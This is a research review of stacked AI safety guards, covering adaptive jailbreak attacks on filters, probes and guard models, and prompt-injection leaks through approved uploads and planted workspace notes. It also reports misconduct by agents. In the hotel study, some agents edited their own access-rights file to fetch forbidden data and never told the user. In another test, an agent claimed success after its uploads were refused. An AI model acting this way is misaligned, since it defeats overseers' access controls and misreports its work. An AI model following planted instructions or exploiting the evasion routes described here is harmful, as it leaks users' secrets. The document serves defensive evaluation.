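Yang tried to calculate how much of the overlap between judges' misses arises because some actions are harder to catch than others, which is the cause of overlap in Eckhardt and Lee's model. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty as the share of the other guards that missed it.

The share of excess joint misses that difficulty explained depended on which other guards Yang used to estimate difficulty. With the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess under the lenient count and 62% under the strict one. When Yang added the rule layer, the shares fell to 32% and 48%, because the rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share, and that the unexplained part is not evidence of a common flaw.

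The other studies have the same problem. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much people disagreed about the answer. This explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14% when difficulty was divided more finely. The sentences people disagree about are evidently not the main ones that mislead models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim first measured difficulty by the errors of small open models, which left the average φ between leading models almost unchanged at 0.47. When they used the errors of other leading models instead, φ fell to 0.28.

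Which actions are hard to catch depends on the kind of guard, as Littlewood and Miller assumed. In Yang's data, the rule layer caught 17 of the 19 actions that all four judges missed. Most of those actions probably came from collections that had helped to shape the rules, so a rule layer might catch fewer unfamiliar actions. Yang also checked whether disguised commands explained the judges' shared misses, and found that two judges were less likely to both miss an action if it was disguised, though the numbers were very small.

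## A seven-guard stack under attackers who adapt

In Yang's test, the rule layer and the AI judges missed largely different actions, but nobody was looking for actions that both would miss. Yang warns developers not to count on similar results against an attacker who looks for such actions. Guards usually do much worse against adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the guards in place.

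Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Scores against fixed attacks overstate protection because developers often build a defence around known attacks, while real attackers can invent new ones.

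Two other comparisons kept more of the test constant. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used the same 21 scenarios, attacking models and defending models throughout. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacking model had 15 rounds to react to the defender's replies. Some of that rise comes from having 15 attempts instead of one.

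*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how defences perform against fixed and adaptive prompt injections. On a small Qwen model, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, a subset they describe as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

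These studies mostly test one defence at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven guards separately, in pairs and as a chain, so their results bear directly on what a later guard adds when the attacker adapts.

### The guards, the targets and the attacks

The chain contains these seven guards, in this order:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which blocks prompts with an unusual surface form
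- two probes, one on a middle layer of the target model and one on an early layer
- a guard model, Llama Guard 3, which classifies both the prompt and the reply
- a priming prompt, which adds text that encourages the target to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which, like SmoothLLM, takes a vote among the target's answers to altered copies of the prompt

The priming prompt and the aggregator are meant to make the target refuse harmful requests more often by changing what it receives. They never block a request themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the two filters and the two probes so that each would block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

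The targets were two older open models, Vicuna-7B, which has little safety training, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses readily. The results below are for Vicuna unless noted. The researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test set that pairs each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request to write a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused charitable donations.

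The first adaptive attack is an automated search that tries about 720 prompts for each behaviour, recombining the ones that work best. It can return a prompt only if the guard under attack lets it through. The researchers ran it three times against each guard, for 300 attempts per guard. In the second adaptive attack, a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its prompt, making about 24 tries per behaviour. The table also includes the plain harmful requests and a fixed attack that adds the same text to every request.

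| Guard | Plain request | Fixed attack | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Priming prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |
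| Perturbation aggregator | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from the fixed attack but none of a sample of 100 prompts from the first adaptive attack, so a developer who tested only the fixed attack would wrongly conclude that the filter gives complete protection. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 adapted ones. Only the guard model greatly reduced the success rate of the first adaptive attack. The aggregator lowered it from 74% to 65%, a modest reduction but too large to put down to chance.

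An automated grader that was not used in the search judged whether each answer was harmful. It sometimes refused to grade an answer, most often when the attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most guards, so the researchers had a second grader judge those answers. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, and judged 494 harmful, while the automated graders judged 402 harmful. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table, but errors of this size could not produce the gap between 3% and 74%.

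### Three questions about overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people mix up three questions when they ask whether two guards fail together. Each question needs its own test.

One question is whether an attacker who works on each guard separately can get the same behaviours past all of them. Suppose an attacker gets the fake-charity plan past the middle-layer probe with one prompt and past the guard model with a different prompt. Both guards are then vulnerable on that behaviour, even if each would have stopped the prompt that got past the other.

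Another question is whether the two guards miss the same prompt. To find out, a tester takes the prompt that got past the probe and submits it to the guard model. Only this kind of test meets the condition for using the joint miss rate formula.

This section examines what gets past the chain when an attacker attacks all of it at once. The attacker looks for a single prompt that gets the fake-charity plan past every guard and still persuades the target to write it.

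Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Two guards can be vulnerable on the same behaviours without missing the same prompt. They can also disagree about every prompt a tester has collected and still both miss a new one, because an attacker who faces both will look for a prompt that gets past both. A shared miss also doesn't determine what the chain will do, because one guard may rewrite the prompt before the next receives it.

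A developer who has tested the guards only one at a time might estimate the chain's weakness by counting the behaviours on which the attack beat every guard. That count can be too high, because there may be no single prompt that beats them all. It can also be too low, because a limited search may fail against one guard by chance, or because the guards may behave differently when connected.

### Which behaviours are reachable past each guard

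To interpret a correlation between two guards, the researchers first measured how consistent the attack was when there was no guard. They ran the first attack against the bare target three times and compared the behaviours on which each run succeeded. The three correlations were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. (This φ compares successful attacks, which require the target to answer as well as the guard to miss the prompt.)

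The correlation of 0.62 was measured with no guard present, so it can come only from the behaviours, the target, the search and the grader. Two sets of grades for the same answers agreed at 0.93, so most of the inconsistency between runs came from the search. A correlation between two guards suggests that the guards themselves share a weakness only if it is clearly above 0.62.

No pair met that standard. Among the 15 pairs that leave out the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five exceeded the baseline of 0.62, and the highest, between the two probes, did so by only 0.03. The three baseline measurements differed by 0.09, so an excess of 0.03 is very little evidence of shared vulnerability. When the researchers used the author's labels for the answers that had them, the baseline fell to 0.59 and no pair exceeded it.

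Attacks still succeeded on the same behaviours much more often than they would if the guards failed independently. Case difficulty accounts for most of the excess. Controlling for how easily each behaviour could be elicited from the unguarded target removed 71% of the correlation, and a statistical model attributed 83% to difficulty.

The experiment gives no good reason to believe that one pair of guards shares more blind spots than another, but it cannot rule this out. With 100 behaviours, the typical 95% interval for a single pair in a single run was 0.34 wide, which is enough to hide a modest shared weakness.

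Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11. These low values are weak evidence that the guard model complements every other guard, because the first attack beat it on only nine of 300 attempts, too few for a correlation to mean much. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only about guards that sometimes fail, and that they have no solution for stronger ones.

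### The same prompt in front of every guard

The researchers collected the final prompts from one run of each search, including the search with no guard, and submitted all 800 prompts to every guard and to the bare target.

| Guard | Prompts blocked | Target's own response unchanged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
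| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven guards left the target's response unchanged on at least 770 of the 800 prompts, so a chain of those four would have been little better than no chain on these prompts.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 with each other. Each also had a φ of 1 with the unguarded target, because neither guard did anything. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that the two guards share a deep flaw, although one reads surface text and the other reads the target's activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the unguarded target in this kind of test.

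The counts also show, for some pairs, whether adding a second guard would have helped. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts and let 14 through. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800, so neither would have caught those 14 if placed after the guard model. In the opposite order, all 800 prompts would have reached the guard model, which would have blocked the same 786.

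Prompts found in a search against one guard worked nearly as well against the others. Excluding the guard model, the average success rate was 71.7% against the guard used in the search and 69.5% against the rest. The rates were close because most of these guards gave the search nothing to adapt to, not because attacks transfer between defences, which is a common explanation for such a pattern. These results come from a single run, so there is no estimate of how much they would vary.

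### Attacking the assembled chain

In the last test, the researchers attacked the whole chain. All seven guards let through 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. The difference is two attempts in 300, too small to show whether the other six guards helped. The researchers therefore removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six, along with four pairs of guards.

In the table, the prediction is the share of behaviours on which the attack had succeeded against every guard in the group separately.

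| Guards in the chain | Success against the chain | Prediction from separate attacks | Success against the best single guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

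No pair did better than its stronger member. A company that added the second guard would have paid to run it, and accepted any extra false refusals, for no measurable gain in security. The six-guard chain improved on its best member, from 65% to 57%, but this was less than half of the 17-point improvement predicted from the separate tests. None of the four pairs combined the priming prompt with the aggregator, the two guards that change what the target receives, so the test doesn't show whether that combination produced the chain's gain.

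Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the overly optimistic predictions to interactions between the guards, which can't be detected by testing one guard at a time. Interactions can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between prediction and result also appeared for the two probes, and neither probe changes the prompt.

Luck in the search is another possible explanation, and the published figures allow a rough check. Two runs with no guard each succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, with a φ of 0.62 between them. By the formula for joint misses, both runs would succeed on about 67%. If those runs were treated as tests of two different guards, the predicted success rate against the pair would be 67%, seven points below the true rate of 74% with no guards. The gaps for the four actual pairs were between seven and nine points. Much of the error for pairs may therefore come from counting a behaviour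 as protected whenever either search happened to fail. A prediction for six guards combines six searches, so there are more chances for an unlucky search to make a behaviour look protected.

Under either explanation, adding up the results of separate tests made the chain look safer than it was. A developer who has to rely on separate tests could at least run each search several times and count a behaviour as reachable if any run succeeds.

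On the same 100 behaviours, Luo and Han (2026) found in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that their best single input guard cut attack success by 80%, and a combination of three cut it by 94%. But they chose the attacks for their success against unguarded models and did not adapt them to the guards.

### The guard model meets a second attack

The second adaptive attack raised the success rate against the guard model, until then the only component that looked worth keeping, from 3% to 19%. This attack made only about one-thirtieth as many tries as the first, so a bigger budget cannot explain the increase. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard model detected the first attack's prompts as jailbreak attempts, whereas the second attack's requests looked harmless.

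They add that the guard model is still useful because 81% of attempts in the second attack failed against it, but 78% failed with no guard at all. This comparison is somewhat biased against the guard model, because each search against a guard started from the prompts found without one and so had more time to succeed. Even so, the guard model appears to have added little against this attack.

According to the combined published counts, an attacker who can use both methods succeeds with at least one of them on 76% of attempts with no guard, 21% with the guard model, and 69% with the aggregator, the next best guard. The guard model is still by far the strongest of the seven by this measure, but it lets through about seven times the share of attempts that it did against the first attack alone.

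The priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing to stop the first attack but held the second to a 7% success rate, the lowest for any guard. A developer who tested only against the second attack might have kept the priming prompt and dropped the guard model, and the first attack would then have succeeded three times in four.

This reversal does not establish that using both guards would help, because the researchers attacked them separately. The results do not show whether the priming prompt would have stopped the 58 attempts that beat the guard model in the second attack. The two kinds of attack also succeeded on rather different behaviours, so overlap measured with one may not hold for the other.

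The conclusion about pairs of guards did hold under the second attack. The φ between two runs against the unguarded target averaged 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded that, by 0.03. This baseline was much lower than the first attack's 0.62, so a correlation between guards is hard to interpret without the baseline for the same attack.

### What seven guards cost in false refusals

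The researchers then sent the 100 matched harmless requests through each guard and through the full chain. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a guard blocked the request or the target declined it.

| Guard or chain | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 100 |
| Likelihood filter | 8 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 8 |
| Early-layer probe | 15 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20 |
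| Middle-layer probe | 26 |
| Guard model | 26 |
| Priming prompt | 39 |
| All seven, combining the separate results | 60 |
| All seven, assembled | 83 |

The full chain refused all 60 requests that had gone unanswered with at least one guard working alone. It also refused 23 others that no single guard had led the target to refuse.

Guards that alter the prompt can cause extra refusals. With only the priming prompt, the target might be more cautious about the harmless question on misused charitable donations but still answer it. With only the aggregator, it might answer most of the altered copies, so the user still gets a reply. With both, the target receives altered copies and is also encouraged to refuse, so it may decline most of them, and the aggregator will then return a refusal. The probes can add to the problem because they read activations that the other guards' changes have already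 affected.

Removing the guard model left most of the extra refusals in place. Without it, the assembled chain made 82 refusals, one fewer than the full chain, while the separate results implied 56. This fits the explanation that guards which change the prompt or context cause most of the extra refusals, but the researchers did not check this by removing those guards one at a time.

Compared with the guard model alone, the full chain reduced the first attack's success from 3.0% to 2.3% and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. Few companies would accept that tradeoff. This chain did worse than a well-designed one would, because four of its seven guards stopped almost nothing under attack. A developer who tested each guard against adapted prompts could have removed those four before building the chain.

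Ordinary users would not meet refusals at this rate either, because the matched requests deliberately resemble harmful ones. The middle-layer probe, whose threshold was meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of the matched requests. On another set of 400 harmless requests designed to expose excessive refusal, the full chain refused 398, while the unguarded target refused about 16%. But fraud investigators, nurses and others with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects may make requests that are closer to these test sets than to ordinary instructions.

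### A target that refuses more readily

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama-2. The first attack succeeded on only 15% of attempts when there was no guard, which made the guards harder to compare.

None of the 300 attempts got past the full chain. But only 1.3% got past the guard model alone, so once again the test could not show a benefit from the other six guards. Without the guard model, those six let through 6.3%. The predicted rate was 1.3%, so the prediction was too low on this target too. The six-guard chain did no better than its best member, the priming prompt, which let through 5.3% by itself.

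The correlations between pairs of the three runs with no guard were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which vary too much to use as a baseline. The first two runs alone gave 0.50, and no pair of guards exceeded that, so without the third run the data would have seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A tester who estimates a baseline from only two runs can easily be misled.

On this target, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, compared with 30 on Vicuna. The 514 blocks hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because almost all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The gates in *ChannelGuard* also blocked often but prevented few successful attacks.

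The strangest result came from the aggregator, against which half of the attempts succeeded, more than three times the rate with no guard. Most of that increase occurred because the search against the aggregator produced stronger prompts. On the same set of those prompts, 42% succeeded against Llama-2 alone and 53% with the aggregator, a difference that chance could explain. The aggregator could still do harm if altering a prompt makes the target less likely to refuse, because most of the altered copies may then get a harmful answer, and the aggregator will return one of those. On Vicuna, however, it reduced success from 76% to 54% on the prompts from the unguarded search.

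The full chain refused all 100 matched harmless requests and all 400 in the second set, so its perfect security score means little. Without any guard, Llama-2 already refused 50 of the 100 matched requests.

Both targets are small by current standards, and the study covers only single-prompt jailbreaks. Its percentages may not apply to a current commercial assistant, whose model and guards could both be much stronger. The errors it found in common testing methods do not depend on model size.

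### How the second version changed the conclusions

These results come from the November 2026 version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The first version, from August, gave a different account of shared failure. It used one attack run per guard and had no baseline from repeated runs without a guard. In that version, all 15 pairs that left out the guard model had a positive φ, from 0.30 to 0.75, and the researchers presented φ as a way to avoid buying two guards that miss the same attacks.

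The August version already attributed most of the correlation to case difficulty. The November version goes further, because its baseline shows that two runs of one attack can produce a similar correlation with no guards at all. The researchers now say that a designer cannot use measurements on this scale to identify which guards are near-substitutes. They also corrected a flaw in an earlier version, where searches against different guards shared random numbers. If two guards had no effect, both searches could follow the same path, which made the guards look more alike than the evidence justified.

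Without the guard model, the result for the remaining six-guard chain reversed between August and November. In August, separate tests of the guards predicted a 19% success rate against this chain, but the attack found no prompt that got past all six. The researchers concluded that separate tests overstate a chain's vulnerability. In November, the attack's success rate was 57%, higher than the predicted 47%.

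At least two changes could have made the later chain easier to beat. In August, the researchers had set the filters' thresholds using the same harmless requests on which they later measured refusals. When they used outside data instead, the attack success rate against the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%. The November searches also started from prompts that already worked on the unguarded target. The researchers made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

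The false refusal rate hardly changed between versions. The full chain refused 81% of the matched harmless requests in August and 83% in November, both far more than the separate tests had implied.

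## Case studies of harmful requests that pass between guards

Several guards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's chain were weak, but a chain can also fail when every guard works as designed. The harm may come from something no guard checks, such as the contents of a message to an approved address or the combined effect of several steps that each look harmless.

### An approved address and an unchecked message

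In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attack, text planted in a project file tells the agent to include a secret from a private settings file.

A guard checks each of the agent's tool calls before it runs, and allows web requests to the approved service. A sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can change and blocks their network access. That block would also stop legitimate uploads, so a mediator outside the sandbox sends any web request the guard has approved.

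The guard received the whole request, but its rule covered only the address. The sandbox could not block the upload because the mediator sent it by a different route. The mediator checked only for the guard's approval, so the secret went out with the report.

The researchers ran 110 trials on a small set of tasks and 300 on a larger one.

| Setup | Harmful attack runs (110 trials) | Harmless runs completed | Harmful attack runs (300 trials) | Harmless runs completed |
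|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard or sandbox | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

In the smaller test, the guard, sandbox and mediator together did no better than the guard alone. In the larger one, the sandbox prevented two changes to protected files, but the number of leaks stayed at four.

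The content check refuses any upload that contains a complete line from a private file. This stopped both leaks in the smaller test. In the larger test, one attack got past the check both times by sending the secret value without the label in front of it, so no complete line matched. In a separate set of 72 trials, the check also missed both attacks that encoded the file before sending it.

In one case from those 72 trials, the second layer, a sandbox, blocked an attack that the guard had allowed. The attack tried to change a protected file through an alias, a second name for the same file. The guard checked only the name, but the sandbox acted on the file itself. The two layers had different information about the same action, unlike in the upload case.

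A stricter rule blocked all web requests and commands once the agent had read a private file. It stopped the encoded leaks, but it also blocked all ten harmless requests and commands that the agent attempted after reading a private file.

Singh and Srinivasa next listed what the agent could publish instead of what it couldn't. The mediator accepted only four exact versions of a public message. In 12 trials comparing this rule with two other setups, it blocked both attacks and both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in the wrong notation. The agent still reported success after all four refusals. In four more trials, a version that accepted other notations for the line break blocked both attacks and let both harmless uploads through. This solved the problem for one fixed message, but a free-text report would still need a guard that can judge its contents.

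The same gap appeared in 80 trials with two existing products, the guard SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell. SafeAgents is partly an escalation cascade, since a scanner decides which calls its AI judge receives. With a mediator added, two encoded copies of the settings file got out without the judge receiving either upload. In 12 other trials, the judge produced no usable verdict and the system blocked the call by default. The researchers left those trials unscored because the judge had not decided to block the calls.

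All these trials used one small local model, attacks that did not adapt, and only two attempts per task and setup. They establish that the gap exists, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often it would matter in practice.

### A business request that the rules allow

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that retrieves hotel reservations. Its user has access to three hotels but is working on only one. The agent's tool takes a hotel's identifier, and the server checks that the user has access to that hotel. In the main test, the user claims to be preparing a comparison and asks for the same figures from another hotel.

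The model is the upstream guard here because it can decline to request the data, and the server's access check is the downstream guard. The model declined in 15 of 41 trials, and all 15 refusals came from three versions of GPT-5.6. In the other 26 trials, the model requested the data and the server supplied it, so the server's conditional catch rate was zero. The access check still worked correctly, because the user did have access to the other hotel.

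Some of the 26 may not have been failures. A manager of three hotels may well need to compare them, and the paper's formal security goal only requires the server to stay within the user's access rights, which it did. But an attacker could also trigger the same tool call by planting text that the agent reads, and the server can't distinguish that call from a legitimate one.

The results of more obvious attacks varied widely by model. When a message was disguised as a system directive, an older GPT model and a Gemini model each followed it in 18 of 18 trials, while Claude and the GPT-5.6 models never did. A company that switches models could therefore lose the protection of its upstream guard, even if it changes nothing else.

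The researchers tried two ways to prevent the retrieval of another hotel's data. The first was an instruction never to retrieve it, which worked in all 33 trials, but these covered only Claude and GPT-5.6. The second was to remove the hotel identifier from the tool, so that a valid call could no longer name a different hotel. The server accepted no call that named one in 56 trials.

Twelve agents got the other hotel's data anyway. The test system recorded the permitted hotel in an ordinary file, and these agents used the command line to edit or replace that file. Eleven used Gemini and one used the older GPT model, and none told the user what it had done. The researchers' first detector looked for a change in the file's location, so it found the five agents that had created a new file but not the seven that had edited the original.

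The company's real system stores access rights in a digitally signed token, which an agent can't alter without the signing key. The server rejected all seven invalid logins that the researchers tried, including some with altered tokens. Removing an option from a tool therefore works only if the agent can't also rewrite the record of its access rights.

### Steps that look harmless one at a time

In *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026), Tan, Dou and colleagues studied attacks that plant instructions in an agent's workspace for later use. For example, a project note says that every release report needs a short diagnostic section. Later, a settings file defines that section as text copied from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies private text into a shared document.

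A guard that checks only the first step receives an ordinary note about formatting, and one that checks only the last step receives a report that follows the project's own rules. The evidence of an attack is in how the steps connect and in the untrusted source of the rules.

Tan and colleagues built 339 such attacks and 23 harmless or borderline tasks. The table gives results for an agent using GPT-5.4. MELON reruns a task with parts hidden to test whether outside text is causing the agent's action. PromptShield is a classifier for prompt injections, and CaMeL restricts where data can flow. DASGuard is the researchers' own defence.

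| Guard | Attack steps that succeeded | Attacks in which every harmful step succeeded | Harmless steps disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| MELON | 92.6% | 83.8% | 2.2% |
| PromptShield (larger version) | 88.7% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL (adapted) | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |

The study did not test these guards in a chain. Separately, 7.4% of attack steps failed against MELON and 11.3% failed against PromptShield. Even if these were entirely different steps, a chain of the two guards would stop less than 19%, assuming that each worked as well as it did alone.

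DASGuard labels text by its source and keeps the label when the agent copies the text or uses it in a later step. If text from an untrusted source is about to become a lasting instruction, DASGuard removes it or blocks the action. Without the source labels, the attack success rate rose from 15.8% to 92.7%, so most of the protection came from the labels.

The researchers revised attacks that failed against GPT-5.4 until they worked, so the 95.5% success rate doesn't show how vulnerable agents are in general. DASGuard also had an advantage because it was designed for this type of attack, and nobody adapted the attacks to get past it. Its 13% disruption rate comes from only 92 harmless steps, but at that rate an agent that takes dozens of steps per task could often run into false alarms.

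### Four memory defences wrapped around one another

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tests four defences for an agent that saves facts from conversations and looks them up later, and reports a failure that did not involve an attacker. Three of the defences screen each message before the agent stores anything: a rule layer with eight patterns, a check on where the text came from, and an AI judge. The fourth, a second AI judge called a reranker, reviews each stored memory when the agent retrieves it.

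Bhowmik combined the defences by wrapping each one around the next. The reranker was written to read the memory store directly, but the wrapping gave it another defence instead, so it failed on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported tests by making the reranker go through the wrappers to reach the store.

The error was easy to notice because it stopped the program. A different fault in Bhowmik's earlier code was harder to spot because the guard still appeared to be running. If calls to an AI judge kept failing, the system treated the content as safe. SafeAgents instead blocked a call when its judge failed.

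Bhowmik then measured how often the defences blocked messages in ordinary conversations with no attacks. The rule layer and the source check never blocked anything, but the source check had no chance to, because the test conversations contained no information about sources. The first AI judge blocked nine of 2,250 messages.

Used alone, the reranker removed only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but it removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A review of 50 removals found only two justified by the memory's content. With all four defences in place, the reranker removed at least one memory for 8.0% of questions, and the agent used 4.5% more tokens, the units of text AI companies usually charge for.

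None of the defences measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points for the reranker, but most of that came from running the test on a different model.

These overheads are far smaller than those of Alotaibi and Ahmed's chain. However, only two of Bhowmik's four defences ever blocked anything, so the study provides little evidence about the overhead of combining guards that block often.

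### Telling a guard that an earlier one approved

A developer might pass the first guard's verdict to the second so that the second has less to do. This could make the second guard less useful, because it may accept the verdict without checking the request.

The closest test comes from *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026). Six open models judged whether content was safe, then judged it again after reading a message about someone else's verdict. In one version, a supposed senior authority called harmful content safe. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct "unsafe" verdict.

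| Model | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% |

A guard that behaved like the small Qwen model would catch almost nothing after a message like this, even if it caught most harmful requests on its own. OLMo's resistance is less useful than it looks because it also flagged most harmless content.

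When the message came from six supposed peers instead, the models followed an "unsafe" verdict much more often than a "safe" one (75% against 17%). Passing on an "unsafe" verdict can therefore cause many false refusals. After a shared message wrongly called harmless content unsafe, a majority of the six models flagged every harmless item in the test.

Code review gives similar results. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code safe or vulnerable. The label influenced all eight. It mainly changed how readily they flagged code as vulnerable, and had less effect on how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code.

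*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that carry out tasks and can refuse harmful ones. The models received a planner's steps either as an ordinary message or with a statement that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. The claim of approval raised compliance with harmful tasks by 16 percentage points for DeepSeek and 11 for Gemini, hardly affected it for GPT-4o-mini, and lowered it by 17 points for Claude. With only 30 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

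When the researchers told models to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell from 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. When they only removed the claim of approval, GPT-4o-mini's compliance rose to 70%. Telling a model to check again may therefore matter more than removing an earlier verdict, though it could also cause more false refusals.

The same study has a result that resembles a conditional catch rate. GPT-4o-mini complied with 43% of plainly worded harmful requests when it received them directly, and with 79% of those for which a Claude planner had written out steps instead of refusing. The claim of approval and the planner's rewording may each have contributed to the increase. But the planner had refused many of the requests, and those it accepted may have been the hardest for models to recognise as harmful.

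These experiments used general-purpose models, most of them small or old by current standards, rather than dedicated guards in a working chain. Their results are still a good reason to hide the upstream guard's verdict from the downstream one unless tests show that the downstream guard can ignore it.

### Evidence lost on the way to a later guard

A later guard may judge poorly if it can't see the evidence, which is a separate issue from whether it sees the earlier guard's verdict. Bhowmik's reranker received short extracts from conversations, without the original message or the user's question, and almost all the removals in a reviewed sample were unjustified. The AI judge that read whole messages blocked far fewer. The two judges also had different instructions, so missing context may not be the only reason. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the original message, but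 has not tested this.

People who approve an agent's actions also catch more unsafe requests when they have more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional approval prompt and 39 of 120 when they had a chronological log. A display designed by the researchers reduced this to 29, though the further improvement could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the new display.

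None of these studies tested an AI guard on both a full record of a harmful request and a summary of the same record. A summary would plausibly cause more misses, since it can leave out the one detail that reveals an attack, but these experiments don't measure the difference. A full record may contain text that misleads the guard, a risk that Anthropic's auto mode is designed to avoid.

### Limits on what an agent can do

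Most guards in this report judge content and can misjudge it. A permission limit, such as cutting off the network or removing an option from a tool, instead makes an action impossible whatever the agent asks for. Baig and colleagues argue that this is a different kind of protection. A guard that misses even a small share of attacks will eventually allow a leak if it faces enough of them, whereas no wording can make a tool name another hotel if it has no way to do so.

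*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument. The researchers asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained instructions to send private data to an outside address. The agent sent the data in 88% of 480 trials. In 95% of the successful attacks, its reply to the user was harmless, so an output guard that read only the reply would have found nothing wrong.

In another test, instructions to ignore commands in web pages reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 67%. A list of approved addresses blocked all 30 attempts, but the attacker's address was not on the list, and Lan and colleagues warn that attackers could send data through a trusted site instead. Singh and Srinivasa's agent leaked its secret to an approved address, so such a list would not have stopped the leak.

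The argument for permission limits therefore holds only if the limit covers the action and the agent can't change the limit. Twelve of the hotel agents did change it. The argument is weakest when the same action can be useful or harmful. For example, blocking the network connection stops an agent from uploading a secret, but it also stops the agent from uploading a report.

How much usefulness a limit takes away depends on how closely it matches the task. Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox alone prevented every leak in the 300-trial test, but it also caused all 12 harmless runs that needed the network to fail. Removing the hotel identifier from the reservation tool also makes honest comparisons harder, unless the company gives users another way to choose a hotel.

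More selective limits interfere less with harmless tasks. Singh and Srinivasa cite published results for Progent, which sets rules for individual tool calls. On a standard set of agent tasks, it reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Singh and Srinivasa also report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on that test set, compared with 84% for an agent without it. These tests used simpler attacks than Tan and colleagues did, and an adapted version of CaMeL did much worse against theirs.

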